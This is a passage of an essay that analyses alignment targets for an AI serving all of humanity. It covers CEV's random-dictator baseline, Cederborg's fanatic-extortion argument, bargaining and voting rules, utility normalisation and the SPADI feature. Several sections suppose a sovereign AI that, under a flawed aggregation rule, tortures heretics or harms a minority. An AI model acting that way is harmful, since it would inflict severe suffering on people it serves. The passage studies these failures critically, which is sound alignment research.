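Past the threshold, ordinary delegates will accept outcomes worse than nothing, which is why they would vote for Cederborg's lesser punishment. If the AI could devise something 20,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline would be 0.99 − 200, or −199.01. Ordinary delegates would then vote for Yudkowsky's hell themselves, since it lowers their utility by only 100. In Cederborg's own example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. He sets no limit on how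 bad the lesser punishment can be, except that the AI must be able to think of something far worse.

### When the deal goes through

The example assumes that delegates represent their people perfectly, care only about expected value, keep their promises and believe that a lottery decides the vote. The belief in the lottery is stranger for CEV's delegates than for Kira's. Kira's delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't know how the votes are counted. CEV's delegates stand for people who know everything the AI knows, yet they have to be wrong about the vote they are taking part in. If they learned the truth, and the 99% agreed on one version of heaven, the 99% could ignore the cruel 1% completely, instead of giving up the future to prevent an outcome that would have lost by 99 votes to 1.

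A deal is possible only if the cruel also want something besides cruelty. Yudkowsky describes people who would prefer to turn others' utility functions upside down. Someone who did this exactly would value hell for others at +100, nothing at 0 and heaven for others at −1. Without a deal, a 1% chance of hell and a 99% chance of heaven would be worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = +0.01 to them, so they would refuse a deal worth 0. No other deal would help, because they would lose whatever an ordinary person gained. Ordinary people's delegates would therefore vote for heaven and the cruel's delegates for hell, and heaven would win the actual count.

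Yudkowsky's deal works only if the 1% prefer the certainty of owning everything to a 1% chance of hell for everyone else. Cederborg's fanatics don't need to care about resources, but they must prefer the certainty of a lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest one. This seems a reasonable assumption about most cruel people, but it means the procedure rewards hateful people only if they are willing to compromise.

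Yudkowsky's sum shows what ordinary delegates would accept if they had to, but they might get better terms. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use the Nash solution, a standard rule from bargaining theory. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of that party's weight, so more probable theories count for more.

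Suppose that ordinary people have a weight of 99% in the parliament and the cruel have a weight *p* of 1%. Suppose also that the cruel value resources in proportion to the amount, and like creating hell only slightly more than owning everything. The rule then gives them a share *p* + *p*²*H* of all resources, where *H* is how many times as bad hell is as heaven is good. For Yudkowsky's numbers, this share is 2%. The cruel would get everything only if *H* were about 9,900. "They can steal the entire future" therefore describes only the worst case for Yudkowsky's numbers, in which the cruel have all the bargaining skill. But the 9,900 threshold is reassuring only if we know that a superintelligence could not create a hell that bad.

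In his note, Yudkowsky called Cederborg's point "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added that nobody who might miss such a problem, possibly including himself, could be trusted to implement CEV. The proposal had been public for seven years by then. This is good evidence for Cederborg's claim that people's intuitions about alignment targets are unreliable, even after they have thought about the subject for a long time. But Yudkowsky conceded only that the baseline was bad, not that every Group AI is dangerous.

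### Smaller fears and fewer haters

One objection is that the numbers are unrealistic. A LessWrong commenter compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by making an absurdly large threat that has a tiny chance of being real. The commenter argued that human preferences have limits. If there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be, relative to how good heaven is, then the lesser and maximum punishments are about equally bad for a heretic, who has no reason to accept the lesser one to avoid the maximum.

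Cederborg replied that one person in a hundred, or even in a thousand, is not a tiny probability. He also doubted that the two punishments would be similar, because the lesser one would be limited to what a heretic could comprehend, while a superintelligence would design the greatest one without that limit.

A limit on how bad hell can be would help, but how much depends on where the limit falls. If hell could be at most 50 times as bad as heaven is good, the cruel 1% could never take everything, though they could still demand up to 51% of it. A limit protects better against very small groups. To take everything, one person in a million would need a hell about a million times as bad as heaven is good, so Cederborg's "tiny number of fanatics" is dangerous only if people can fear something that much.

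The same commenter thought that a sound design should give nobody a reason to threaten harm. That would work against people who threaten hell as a tactic, because they would stop once the threats failed. But Cederborg's fanatics actually want the punishment, and would vote for the maximum even if nobody offered them anything.

Another objection is that extrapolation would remove the hatred before the delegates met, as it removes the wish for revenge in Yudkowsky's example. Another commenter argued that people disagree morally largely because their experience, knowledge and reflection differ, and that extrapolation would reduce those differences. The idea of heresy might also stop making sense to people who knew the truth about the universe. This commenter guessed a 20% chance that beliefs like the fanatics' would not survive.

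Cederborg answered that wanting heretics to suffer can be a value rather than a mistaken belief, and new facts needn't change a person's values. He also argued that extrapolation could make some people more hateful, and gave the example of two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who seem identical in any political debate. Todd opposes all suffering, while Jeff cares more about whether people have the right morality. Jeff stays civil only because he assumes that people who eat meat are misinformed. When he learns that many of them would still eat it after learning everything and thinking it over, he decides that they deserve punishment.

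Nobody knows how many people are like Jeff. The commenter quoted questionnaire results in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Ticking a box in anger is weak evidence of what someone would want after perfect reflection, so far fewer might agree after extrapolation. If extrapolation removed the cruelty from 99 out of every 100 cruel people, a cruel 1% would become one person in 10,000, and the threshold for taking everything in the bargaining calculation would rise from 99 to 9,999. This would be a large improvement, but it would not make the bargain safe if the possible punishments have no limit.

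Cederborg warns against solving the problem by adjusting the extrapolation until people like Jeff become harmless. The designers would then be choosing people's values for them while claiming to discover those values, and they would have to use the same procedure on everyone else.

### Changing what happens without a deal

The baseline is the easiest part to replace. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that moral theories don't really bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and whoever sets up the model has to choose a baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several options, and the choice makes a large difference to Yudkowsky's example.

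One option is to assume that if the delegates fail to agree, everyone gets the worst outcome available to them. This is more dangerous than the lottery because ordinary delegates would start from −100. Under the same assumptions as before, the Nash solution would give the cruel everything. Another option is for the AI to do nothing. If that is worth 0 to everyone, the cruel can no longer use the threat of hell, and the same calculation gives them 1% of resources, in proportion to their numbers.

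Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already shown that a bad baseline can give a very unlikely theory control. Suppose a person has 99% belief in a theory that favours one option and 1% belief in a theory that favours a second. The second option can still win if failing to agree is far worse than either option according to the likelier theory, but only slightly worse than the first option according to the unlikely one. They left open whether real decisions meet this condition. They tentatively preferred a different method, which adds up how good each option is according to each theory, weighted by the theory's probability.

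The designers could also tell the delegates the truth about the vote. Cederborg accepts that his thought experiment fails without the supposed lottery, but he objects that any majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everybody else.

Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard against a different danger. On Arbital, he worried that 90% of extrapolated humanity might be "selfish bastards" who would happily keep artificial people as slaves. He suggested extrapolating the people who helped build the AI and giving them a single yes-or-no vote on the result of extrapolating everyone. If they voted no, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would act with no concern for others. The contributors would then vote again, and if they voted no a second time, the AI would shut down safely.

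This check might also guard against a cruel 1%. The contributors would presumably reject a future that fanatics had secured with the threat of hell, and the second attempt would leave out the fanatics' hatred. But Steve would not share the contributors' power to reject a future, so his safety would depend on whether they found his fate too horrible to allow.

### Allowing only what harms nobody

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, suggested a more general fix, in which a randomly drawn delegate could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence. Torturing heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so no delegate could choose it or use it as a threat.

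Cederborg thinks this rule would leave the AI unable to do anything. He imagines Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. Bob would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic who doesn't want to be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than he would be without it, and if it spares him, the outcome is worse than having no AI by Bob's standard. One Bob and one Dave are enough to block every action, and Cederborg thinks a population of billions is certain to contain both.

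A commenter replied with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake, and the AI can make 20 more. The fanatic likes getting cake and dislikes heretics getting any. If he gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 and loses 9, so he is better off by 2, and the heretics are better off too. Spiteful people already trade with those they dislike, and a superintelligence would have far more to offer them.

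The example shows that a Pareto improvement can exist even when people are spiteful. It doesn't resolve Bob's case, because no amount of cake would make him accept an unethical AI. The commenter eventually agreed that Cederborg was right about this baseline and proposed instead comparing each action with a world in which the AI already exists but does nothing. Bob could not then object that the AI had been built, since it would exist either way.

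Cederborg responded with a second Bob, who differs from the first only in how he regards an AI that never acts. The second Bob sees it as an object rather than an unethical person in charge of the world, so in his view things get worse as soon as it acts without punishing Dave. The commenter found this less convincing and suggested ignoring any wish for another person to be worse off.

Cederborg argues that removing such wishes would not be enough, because people can block each other without any hatred. He imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once took the stones of an old temple to make a newer one, which has since fallen down. Intef thinks that anyone able to rebuild the older temple with those stones must do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. If each would rather have no AI than one that fails in this duty, no action suits both.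 Neither wishes anyone harm, and almost nobody else would mind which temple the AI rebuilt.

Cederborg's argument works if designers count every strong objection as a loss to the person who holds it, even an objection to something that will never affect that person's life. Economists don't usually do this. When they call a tax reform a Pareto improvement, they don't count the objections of people who think heretics should suffer and so would dislike a reform that made heretics richer. If an AI's designers ignored such objections too, there might be plenty of Pareto improvements, especially with the resources of other stars to share out. But the designers would then be deciding which wishes about other people count, which is the approach Cederborg himself prefers.

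If the rule permits no actions, it at least fails safely. The AI would do nothing, and Steve would be no worse off than if nobody had built it, unless another project then built something worse. Cederborg is concerned because he expects the designers to reject this result and loosen the rule until it permits something. The people who are hardest to satisfy would then have the strongest bargaining position again.

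### Theories don't hate each other

Cederborg says that the random-dictator baseline works perfectly well for the case it was designed for, one person who is unsure about morality. The theories in Kira's parliament disagree about what Kira should eat, but none of them includes a wish for another theory to suffer, and a theory has no life that anyone could make miserable. If the delegates who oppose eating pork won the lottery, Kira would go without pork pie, which the human-welfare delegates would regard as a small loss of pleasure. With a baseline this mild, bargaining helps every delegate, because none of them gains by making the alternative to a deal worse for the others.

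One person's theories can still be violently opposed. Someone might think it 1% likely that God requires them to torture unbelievers, though this would be monstrous on every other theory they take seriously. The delegates for these theories would then face a version of Yudkowsky's sum, so the procedure isn't perfectly safe even for one person. But such a theory is rare among those that people are seriously unsure about, and someone whose imaginary parliament voted for torture could stop consulting it.

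This rare case becomes common when people replace the theories. People have lives that others can ruin, and some people want to do so. Steve also could not ignore the result, because a sovereign AI would carry it out without asking him.

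## An AI that follows the majority, and one that adds up everyone's utility

Most people would probably say that an AI serving a group should do what the majority wants, or add up how much everyone wants each option and choose the option with the largest total. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that an AI following the majority would let 51% of people do anything to the other 49%, and that an AI adding up utilities could end up obeying one very unusual person.

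### The option that beats every other

With two options, the majority's choice is whichever gets more votes. With more options, voting theorists often use the *Condorcet criterion*, under which a candidate who would defeat all others in one-on-one elections should win (Garrabrant, 2022, *Voting Theory Introduction*). Formally, let *v* be a randomly chosen voter and *v*(*c*) the value that voter places on option *c*. If the probability that *v*(*c*) > *v*(*d*) is above ½ for every other option *d*, the rule must choose *c* with certainty. Two well-known voting rules, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, meet the criterion and differ only in how they pick a winner when no option beats all the others.

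The criterion uses only the order of people's preferences, which can lead to odd results. Suppose Steve, Ana and Ben are choosing a leader. Each values being leader at 1, being led by a neighbour at 0, and having no leader at 0.2. "No leader" beats each candidate by two votes to one, so it must win. Yet all three would rather draw lots for leader, which is worth ⅓ to each on average.

Garrabrant therefore proposed a weaker requirement, the *lottery Condorcet criterion*. An option is required to win only if it would beat every other option and every lottery over the options, with voters judging a lottery by its expected utility. "No leader" loses to drawing lots by three votes to none, so it no longer has to win. Garrabrant also designed a voting rule to fit this criterion but could not prove that it always produces an answer. A later post, *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*,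 addresses that problem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models with a rule from the same family, because the standard method can override what most people prefer.

### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything, including that it would be "sort of nice", other things being equal, if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Suppose each person in the majority values their favourite future at 1 with the harm and 0.99 without it, while each person in the minority values that future at 0 with the harm and 1 without it.

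The harm wins by 51 votes to 49. Because the bloc agrees about everything, its favourite future also beats every other option, so any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion has to choose it. The lottery version of the criterion gives the same result, since the bloc prefers its favourite future for certain to any lottery. Average utility is 0.51 with the harm and about 0.995 without it, but neither criterion depends on average utility. The result would be the same even if the bloc valued the harmless future at 0.999999.

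Under some rules that fail the criterion, the bloc still gets what it wants. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, the harmful future wins with 51% of the vote. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, can protect the minority. Suppose the bloc ranks a third option last and the minority ranks it second. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, the harmful future gets 102 points from 100 voters and the harmless one gets 149.

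This protection is fragile. If we add a second version of the harm, which everyone ranks just below the original, and award 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the original harm gets 202 points and the harmless future 198. The Borda count uses places in a ranking as a rough measure of how strongly people feel, so adding near-copies of an option can change which option wins.

### What holds majorities back

Cederborg does not object to the Condorcet criterion in elections. Voters choose people for offices with limited powers, and no elected government can persecute 49% of the population without harm or risk to itself. Courts can strike down its laws. The police and soldiers who would have to carry out the persecution may refuse, and some will have relatives in the minority. The economy depends on the minority's work, and the minority may fight. Majorities also shift, so someone who votes with the winners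 on religion may lose on taxes and need allies next year.

These losses matter most when the majority's preference is weak. In the example, each member of the bloc gains only 0.01 from the harm. If persecution carried a 2% chance of a civil war that they valued at 0, the harmful future would be worth 0.98 to them. They could have 0.99 in peace, so they would vote against persecution.

A sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk. It doesn't need soldiers who might refuse orders, it can replace the minority's labour, and nobody could hope to defeat it. The bloc can then harm the minority without losing anything itself, so a preference it would have given up rather than risk a civil war determines what happens to billions of people.

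Whether courts and repeated elections survive, however, depends on the AI's design as well as its power. Designers could give everyone rights that the AI must respect whatever the majority wants, though it would then follow the majority only within those limits. They could also have it consult people every year, so that people who lose one vote might win a later one. But unless something protected the later votes, a majority could use the first vote to abolish them.

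### How solid is a majority?

A bloc of 51% that agrees about everything is an extreme assumption. If 95% of people took the same side on each of 14 unrelated questions, fewer than half would be on the majority side of all 14, since 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. Real opinions cluster, so agreement would fall more slowly, but a plan for the whole world involves far more than 14 questions.

A majority that agrees only about the harm can still prevent any harmless plan from beating every other. If its members want the harm whatever else happens, 51% will prefer any plan with the harm added to the same plan without it. But a harmful plan may not beat every other either. The minority could try to win over 2% of the population, bloc members who care very little about the harm, by offering them extra resources. The rest of the bloc could match the offer and keep the harm, and the minority could then make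 an offer to a different 2%. If every plan loses to some other plan, the Condorcet criterion doesn't pick a winner, and the outcome depends on how the voting rule handles cycles. A completely solid bloc prevents this because its members already share a favourite plan, so the minority has nothing better to offer them.

Such cycles don't require bribery. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer's *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* studies votes on several yes-or-no issues, where taking the majority's side on each issue can produce a package that most voters dislike. For example, suppose five voters vote on three issues they consider equally important. Two voters want "yes" on everything, and each of the other three wants "yes" on a different single issue. "Yes" wins each issue by three votes to two, but three of the five voters prefer "no" on everything to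 "yes" on everything, and no package beats all the others.

An AI might make solid blocs more likely than they are in politics. Cederborg notes that extrapolation and clever AIs could help people coordinate, and that many people may want to share the majority's values. If so, a small lead could grow into broad agreement. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. The 51% case shows what these rules permit, but is weak evidence about what an AI using them would probably do.

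### Adding up everyone's utility

If the designers have a common scale for utilities, adding them up seems to solve the problem, because the 49% lose far more from the harm than the 51% gain. But Steve's utility function can use numbers from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000 and still describe the same preferences, so the designers can't tell from the raw numbers whether he cares more than Ana does. Harsanyi's theorem, a classic argument for adding up utilities, doesn't settle which scale to use.

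MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively recommend giving everyone's utilities the same *variance*. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and it measures how widely they are spread. Under this rule, the AI divides each person's utilities by their *standard deviation*, which is the square root of the variance. Everyone's utilities then have a variance of 1, and the AI adds them up.

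Giving everyone's utilities the same variance is meant to give everyone an "equal say". Someone who values all the options equally has no influence on which one gets the highest total. Suppose everyone starts from that position and can spread their utilities apart by the same amount. If that amount is measured as ordinary geometric distance, with one dimension for each option, everyone ends up with the same standard deviation. MacAskill and colleagues also argue from voting power. They show that, with equal variance, everyone would expect to gain the same amount, by their own standard, from a small increase in their influence.

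This rule deals with the *utility monster*, an imaginary person whose preferences are so strong that they outweigh everyone else's. Multiplying all your utilities by a million gives you no extra influence, because the AI divides them by a million. MacAskill and colleagues mostly discuss one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, though they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They don't propose using the method to govern the world.

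### The man who wants one thing

Cederborg's objection involves a different Bob from the one who wanted the AI to punish heretics. This Bob gives one option the highest possible utility and every other option the lowest. Suppose there are *N* options and they all count equally. The calculation is as follows.

1. Bob values his favourite option at 1 and the rest at 0. His average is 1/*N*.
2. His variance is (1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*), so for large *N* his standard deviation is about 1/√*N*.
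3. To bring this up to 1, the AI multiplies his utilities by about √*N*. Bob now gains about √*N* if the AI chooses his favourite.
4. An ordinary person who rates half the options high and half low gets scaled values of +1 and −1, which have a variance of 1. That person can lose at most 2.
5. Bob therefore outweighs *k* such people when √*N* is greater than 2*k*. For 8 billion people, √*N* must exceed 1.6 × 10¹⁰, so *N* must exceed about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

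With 100 options, Bob outweighs five people, and with a million he outweighs about 500 people. He outweighs all of humanity once there are about 3 × 10²⁰ options, and 68 independent yes-or-no decisions are enough to produce that many combinations (2⁶⁸). An AI that could reorganise the world would have far more options than that, so it would choose Bob's favourite even if everyone else considered it the worst possible outcome.

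Bob has no more say than anyone else when averaged over all the options, because he puts all his weight on one and has no influence over choices among the rest. If the AI faced a long series of decisions between a few randomly chosen options, Bob's favourite would hardly ever come up. But an AI that searches all its options for the largest total will always find Bob's favourite.

Someone less extreme than Bob, who would accept any of a trillion versions of the same demand, would still outweigh everyone else once *N* exceeded about 2.6 × 10³², which takes 108 yes-or-no decisions. If there were several people like Bob with different demands, each would contribute about the same amount to the total, so the choice between them would depend on everyone else's utilities. The AI would choose whichever demand the rest of humanity minded least, which might be harmless.

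### Counting the options

Step 4 of the calculation understates how much Bob's opponents can lose, because 2 is the smallest gap between best and worst that anyone with a variance of 1 can have. Someone whose ratings are spread evenly from best to worst can lose about 3.5, which raises the number of options Bob needs to about 7.7 × 10²⁰. If only one option in a million were any good for ordinary people, each could lose about 1,000, and Bob would need about 6.4 × 10²⁵ options. An AI with 86 yes-or-no decisions to make would have more options than that, so Bob would still win.

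Cederborg argues that ordinary people have many options close to their best and many close to their worst. If Steve's ideal world is full of people living pleasant lives, small changes to who they are and how they live would leave it almost as good for him. This seems right, and it means that as the AI's power grows, options multiply near both the best and the worst for Steve, but not for Bob.

The count also depends on how finely the designers describe the options. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that equal-variance scaling changes when designers duplicate an option or add details that nobody cares about, such as the colour of a proposal's ink. Suppose there are three plans, A, B and C. Bob wants only A, and five other people want only B. Everyone has one good option out of three, so each has the same stake, about 2.1, and B wins easily.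 If the designers instead list 50 versions of B and 49 of C that differ only in ink colour, Bob's stake rises to just over 10, while each of the others' falls to 2. Bob now outweighs the other five combined, although nobody's wishes have changed.

Designers can give options different weights. MacAskill and colleagues would weight each option by the decision-maker's *fundamental prior*, which is how likely that person would have thought the option before seeing any evidence. If Bob's favourite has weight *w*, he gains about 1/√*w*. A weight of one in 10,000 would let him outweigh only 50 people. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, Armstrong accepts that such weights make sensitivity to duplicates more reasonable.

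But weights can't guard against every possible Bob, because they have to add up to 1. If there are vastly more than 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, nearly all must have weights below the danger level, and the designers would have to hope that nobody's single obsession was among these. They would also have to decide whose prior to use, since people disagree about what is likely. MacAskill and colleagues reply that any method of combining people's preferences has to settle on one set of probabilities. That is a fair defence against rival methods, but the designers' choice of prior would still determine how much power Bob has.

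### Other ways to scale

MacAskill and colleagues discuss two close relatives of equal variance. One makes the average difference between two randomly chosen options the same for everyone. The other does this for the average distance from the median option, the one in the middle of a person's ranking. Cederborg notes that Bob wins under these too, and in fact he needs far fewer options. Setting everyone's *range*, the gap between their best and worst options, to 1 stops him completely:

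| What the scaling makes equal | Most that Bob can gain | Most that a half-and-half person can lose | Options Bob needs to outweigh 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | √*N* | 2 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Average difference between two options | *N*/2 | 2 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Average distance from the median | *N* | 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Range | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

Armstrong calls equal range the "dumbest" of the methods he compares but finds that it has the best formal properties. Duplicate options and irrelevant details do not affect it. But it favours people who rate every future as either acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose a zealot gives 1 to every future in which shops close on Sundays and 0 to every other. A thousand neighbours give 0 and 1 only to the worst and best futures they can imagine, so Sunday closing lowers each neighbour's score by only 0.0005. Together they lose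 0.5 and the zealot gains 1, so the shops close.

MacAskill and colleagues reject equal range because of a similar case. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equal range makes a lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so it implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. If an AI could cause extreme suffering, though, it might be worth letting a zealot win an argument about shop hours to stop Bob.

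Another suggestion avoids counting options. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong takes the gap between each utility function's best result and what it could expect if a randomly chosen one decided everything, and scales that gap to 1. The random dictator is used only to measure the gap, and there is no bargaining. With people in place of theories, Bob could gain only about 1. But the method brings back the 51% problem. Members of the bloc are nearly satisfied already, since they expect 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.9951 from a random dictator, so their gap is only 0.0049. Scaling it to 1 magnifies their 0.01 gain from the harm to about 2.04. The minority's gap is 0.51, so their loss of 1 becomes about 1.96. For every 100 people, the harm now adds 104 to the total and subtracts 96, so the AI chooses it.

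A commenter on Armstrong's first post suggested making a dollar worth the same under every theory, but accepted that this could go badly wrong for theories that don't care about dollars. If the rule were applied to people, it would give enormous weight to anyone who had almost no use for money. A commenter on the random-dictator post described a problem with timing. Someone who fixes the scale while unsure how large the universe is may end up putting nearly all their effort into total utilitarianism, or almost none, once they learn its size.

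Designers could instead restrict the AI to a short list of options. With 100 options, Bob outweighs at most five people, and if his favourite isn't listed he has no influence. But whoever writes the list makes most of the decisions. Rescaling for each new list also causes inconsistency. MacAskill and colleagues prove that any scaling of this kind can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A in three separate choices. Such scaling also can't account for a person caring more about one decision than another, because it gives everyone the same total stake in both.

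### How much strength of feeling should count

The Condorcet criterion ignores how strongly people feel, so a bloc that barely cares can ruin the lives of people who care a great deal. Adding up utilities counts strength of feeling, but the scaling can give Bob's wishes extra weight because they are narrow rather than strong. Equal range avoids both results. Bob can never count for more than one person, and the bloc could win only if each member gained at least 96% of what each victim lost, since 0.49/0.51 is about 0.96.

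Scaling everyone's utility to the same range still does little to protect one person against everyone else. Suppose 8 billion people would like Steve to give up his religion, and each would gain a billionth of their range if he did. Together they gain 8 and Steve can lose at most 1, so total utility is higher if he gives it up. A majority vote gives the same result. Counting how strongly people feel protects large minorities from a majority that doesn't care much, but it can't protect one person from enough people with weak preferences about him.

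These cases support Cederborg's warning that rules that seem reasonable elsewhere can fail when a powerful AI follows them. They give less support to the idea that all Group AIs fail for one reason. The 51% case depends on people who want to harm others. Bob may have no wishes about anyone else, and could ruin Steve's life simply because the one world he finds acceptable has no room for Steve. Giving everyone's utility function the same range stops Bob, but the AI remains just as responsive to other people's wishes about Steve.

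### When there is only one principal

Neither problem arises for an AI that serves only Steve, if he has a single consistent utility function. There is no minority for him to outvote. The scale doesn't matter either, because multiplying all his utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best for him.

But Steve might be unsure which moral theory is true. If he followed the one he thought most likely, he could do something that was slightly better according to a theory he was 51% sure of, but monstrous according to the rest. Bostrom's pretend lottery was meant to prevent this. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that following the most likely theory and equal-variance scaling can both recommend a series of choices that is worse than the alternative according to every theory the person believes might be true.

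A moral theory can also resemble Bob by valuing only one option. If Steve gave such a theory 1% of his belief, and the rest to theories that rate half the options high and half low, that one option would be chosen once there were more than about 39,000 options. Cederborg thinks this isn't a concern in practice, partly because a person weighs only a few actions at a time. But MacAskill and colleagues prefer to scale theories across every decision a person might face, which involves far more options. And if a sovereign AI used the method to resolve Steve's moral doubts, it would have as many options as an AI serving humanity. *N* is huge because the AI is powerful, regardless of how many principals it has.

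Cederborg's stronger reason, which also applied to the parliament, is that one person's theories rarely demand harm to each other. Few people would take seriously a theory that values only one option, either. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, Armstrong similarly sets extortion aside for a single agent because its opponent is itself. But an AI that serves 8 billion people has to count all of them, including Bob.

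## Whether a group's AI can let each person decide about themselves

A majority vote, a sum of utilities and a parliament of delegates endanger Steve in different ways. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that repairing each rule separately would miss the underlying fault, which is that none of them gives Steve any particular say over what the AI comes to want for him.

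### The general argument

Cederborg's argument has four premises.

1. A powerful AI that wants a certain outcome for Steve will find a way to bring it about, even if it has to work around constraints.
2. An AI that takes its goal from billions of people gives Steve a negligible say over what it wants for him, unless its designers specifically give him one.
3. Without that say, Steve has no reason to expect the AI to want to help him rather than hurt him, so the say is necessary for his safety.
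4. No Group AI can give everyone such a say.

He concludes that Steve should oppose every Group AI, whatever its aggregation rule.

*Self-referring influence* is a person's meaningful say over which preferences about that person an AI adopts. Cederborg says that a target has the Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI) feature if it gives everyone this influence. Suppose Ana wants Steve to stop smoking. An ordinary voting rule counts both their wishes and compares them. With self-referring influence, Steve has a meaningful say in whether the AI counts Ana's wish at all. He gets no extra say over Ana, or over matters like parks and taxes.

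Everyone can have this influence at once because it covers which wishes the AI adopts, not what happens in the world. Steve and Ana can each control which wishes about themselves the AI adopts, even though they can't both control what it does with a historical monument they both love. So the influence doesn't guarantee Steve an outcome he likes. An AI that doesn't intend to hurt him might still treat the monument in a way he can't bear. Cederborg therefore claims only that self-referring influence is necessary for safety, and says that a target could have it and still be terrible.

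### Dave's knuckles

To show that no Group AI can have the SPADI feature, Cederborg imagines a population of billions that includes Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and the AI can change him without side effects. People agree about everything else, including how to share resources, and they agree that everyone feels equally strongly about Dave's knuckle-cracking. Everyone, including Dave, accepts that the group's will is to put a stop to it. Nobody has any view about personal autonomy or whether an AI should do what groups want.

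Cederborg says that every Group AI would change Dave, because leaving him alone would clearly not be what this group wants. An AI with the SPADI feature would leave him alone, because any aim of changing him could only have come from wishes he had no control over. An AI cannot both change Dave and leave him alone, so no Group AI has the SPADI feature.

The case is contrived, but this doesn't weaken the argument's logic. An alignment target is a rule for what to do with any population, so two targets that prescribe different actions for even one possible population are different targets. The claim that every Group AI would change Dave still needs checking.

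Most of the proposed rules would change Dave. If each person scores 1 for getting their way about the knuckles and 0 otherwise, then in a population of 8 billion, changing Dave totals 7,999,999,999 and leaving him alone totals 1. A majority vote would also change him. Under the Rawlsian rule the two options tie, because somebody gets 0 either way, but the usual tie-break is to compare the next worst-off person, and that favours changing him. In a parliament, Dave's delegate would have nothing to offer the other delegates in exchange for their votes, because they already agree with him about everything else.

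However, an AI that acts only on wishes everybody shares would leave Dave alone. Cederborg would reply that such an AI isn't a Group AI, and the scenario gives him some support, since even Dave says that the group wants him changed. But this reply fits awkwardly with his view that a group has no will until someone chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes. The people in the scenario can agree about the group's will only if they already share such a rule, and an AI's designers might have chosen a different one. Cederborg's 2023 definition also covered an AI that consults everybody and acts only on unanimous wishes. His proof needs a narrower definition, under which a large enough majority must be able to decide what the AI does to one person.

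Under the narrower definition, the incompatibility is real but less surprising. Designers can't promise both that every person will have a say over their own life and that the group's wishes will always prevail.

### Groups that value autonomy

Real people do have views about autonomy. Suppose Dave's neighbours still dislike the cracking but care more about people running their own lives. An ordinary Group AI would then leave him alone. If he changed his mind and asked to lose the habit, it would help him, so in this population his own wish decides what the AI does.

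This isn't a counterexample to Cederborg's proof, because the AI's design gives Dave no say of his own. The same AI would change him if his neighbours stopped caring about autonomy. Cederborg accepts that a Group AI and an AI with the SPADI feature can behave alike in some populations. But the example weakens the inference from the proof to the danger, because Steve will live in the actual population and needs to know what its people want.

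A constitution is a harder case. Suppose the group votes that the AI may never alter anyone without their consent, and that no later vote can repeal this. If everybody later turns against Dave, the AI still won't alter him without his consent. It will be following the group's earlier wishes over its current ones, so whether it is still a Group AI depends on which wishes count. Either way, designing an AI to do whatever the founding vote says doesn't guarantee Dave any protection. The people in Cederborg's scenario don't care about autonomy, so they would never have passed the rule. To guarantee the rule for every population, designers have to write it in themselves.

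### How small a say Steve has

Steve's influence over his own life depends on how many other people there are and how much they care about how he lives. If nobody else minds how he spends his evenings, he will get his wish under most rules.

Even when everyone's utilities have the same range, 8 billion very weak preferences can outweigh Steve's wish to keep his religion. If only the 1,000 people who know him cared about it, and keeping it was worth half his range to him, they would have to gain more than 0.05% of their own ranges on average to outweigh him. Nearly all of the 8 billion have never heard of Steve, but anyone who wants every heretic to convert has a wish that includes him, and an AI that considers everyone's wishes in full would count it.

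The premise that Steve has a negligible say holds wherever other people, on balance, have even a slight preference about how people like him should live, but not for the many private matters to which others are indifferent. A parliament would also let his delegate trade influence on other matters for control over his private life, if he had something the others wanted.

### Boundaries around a person

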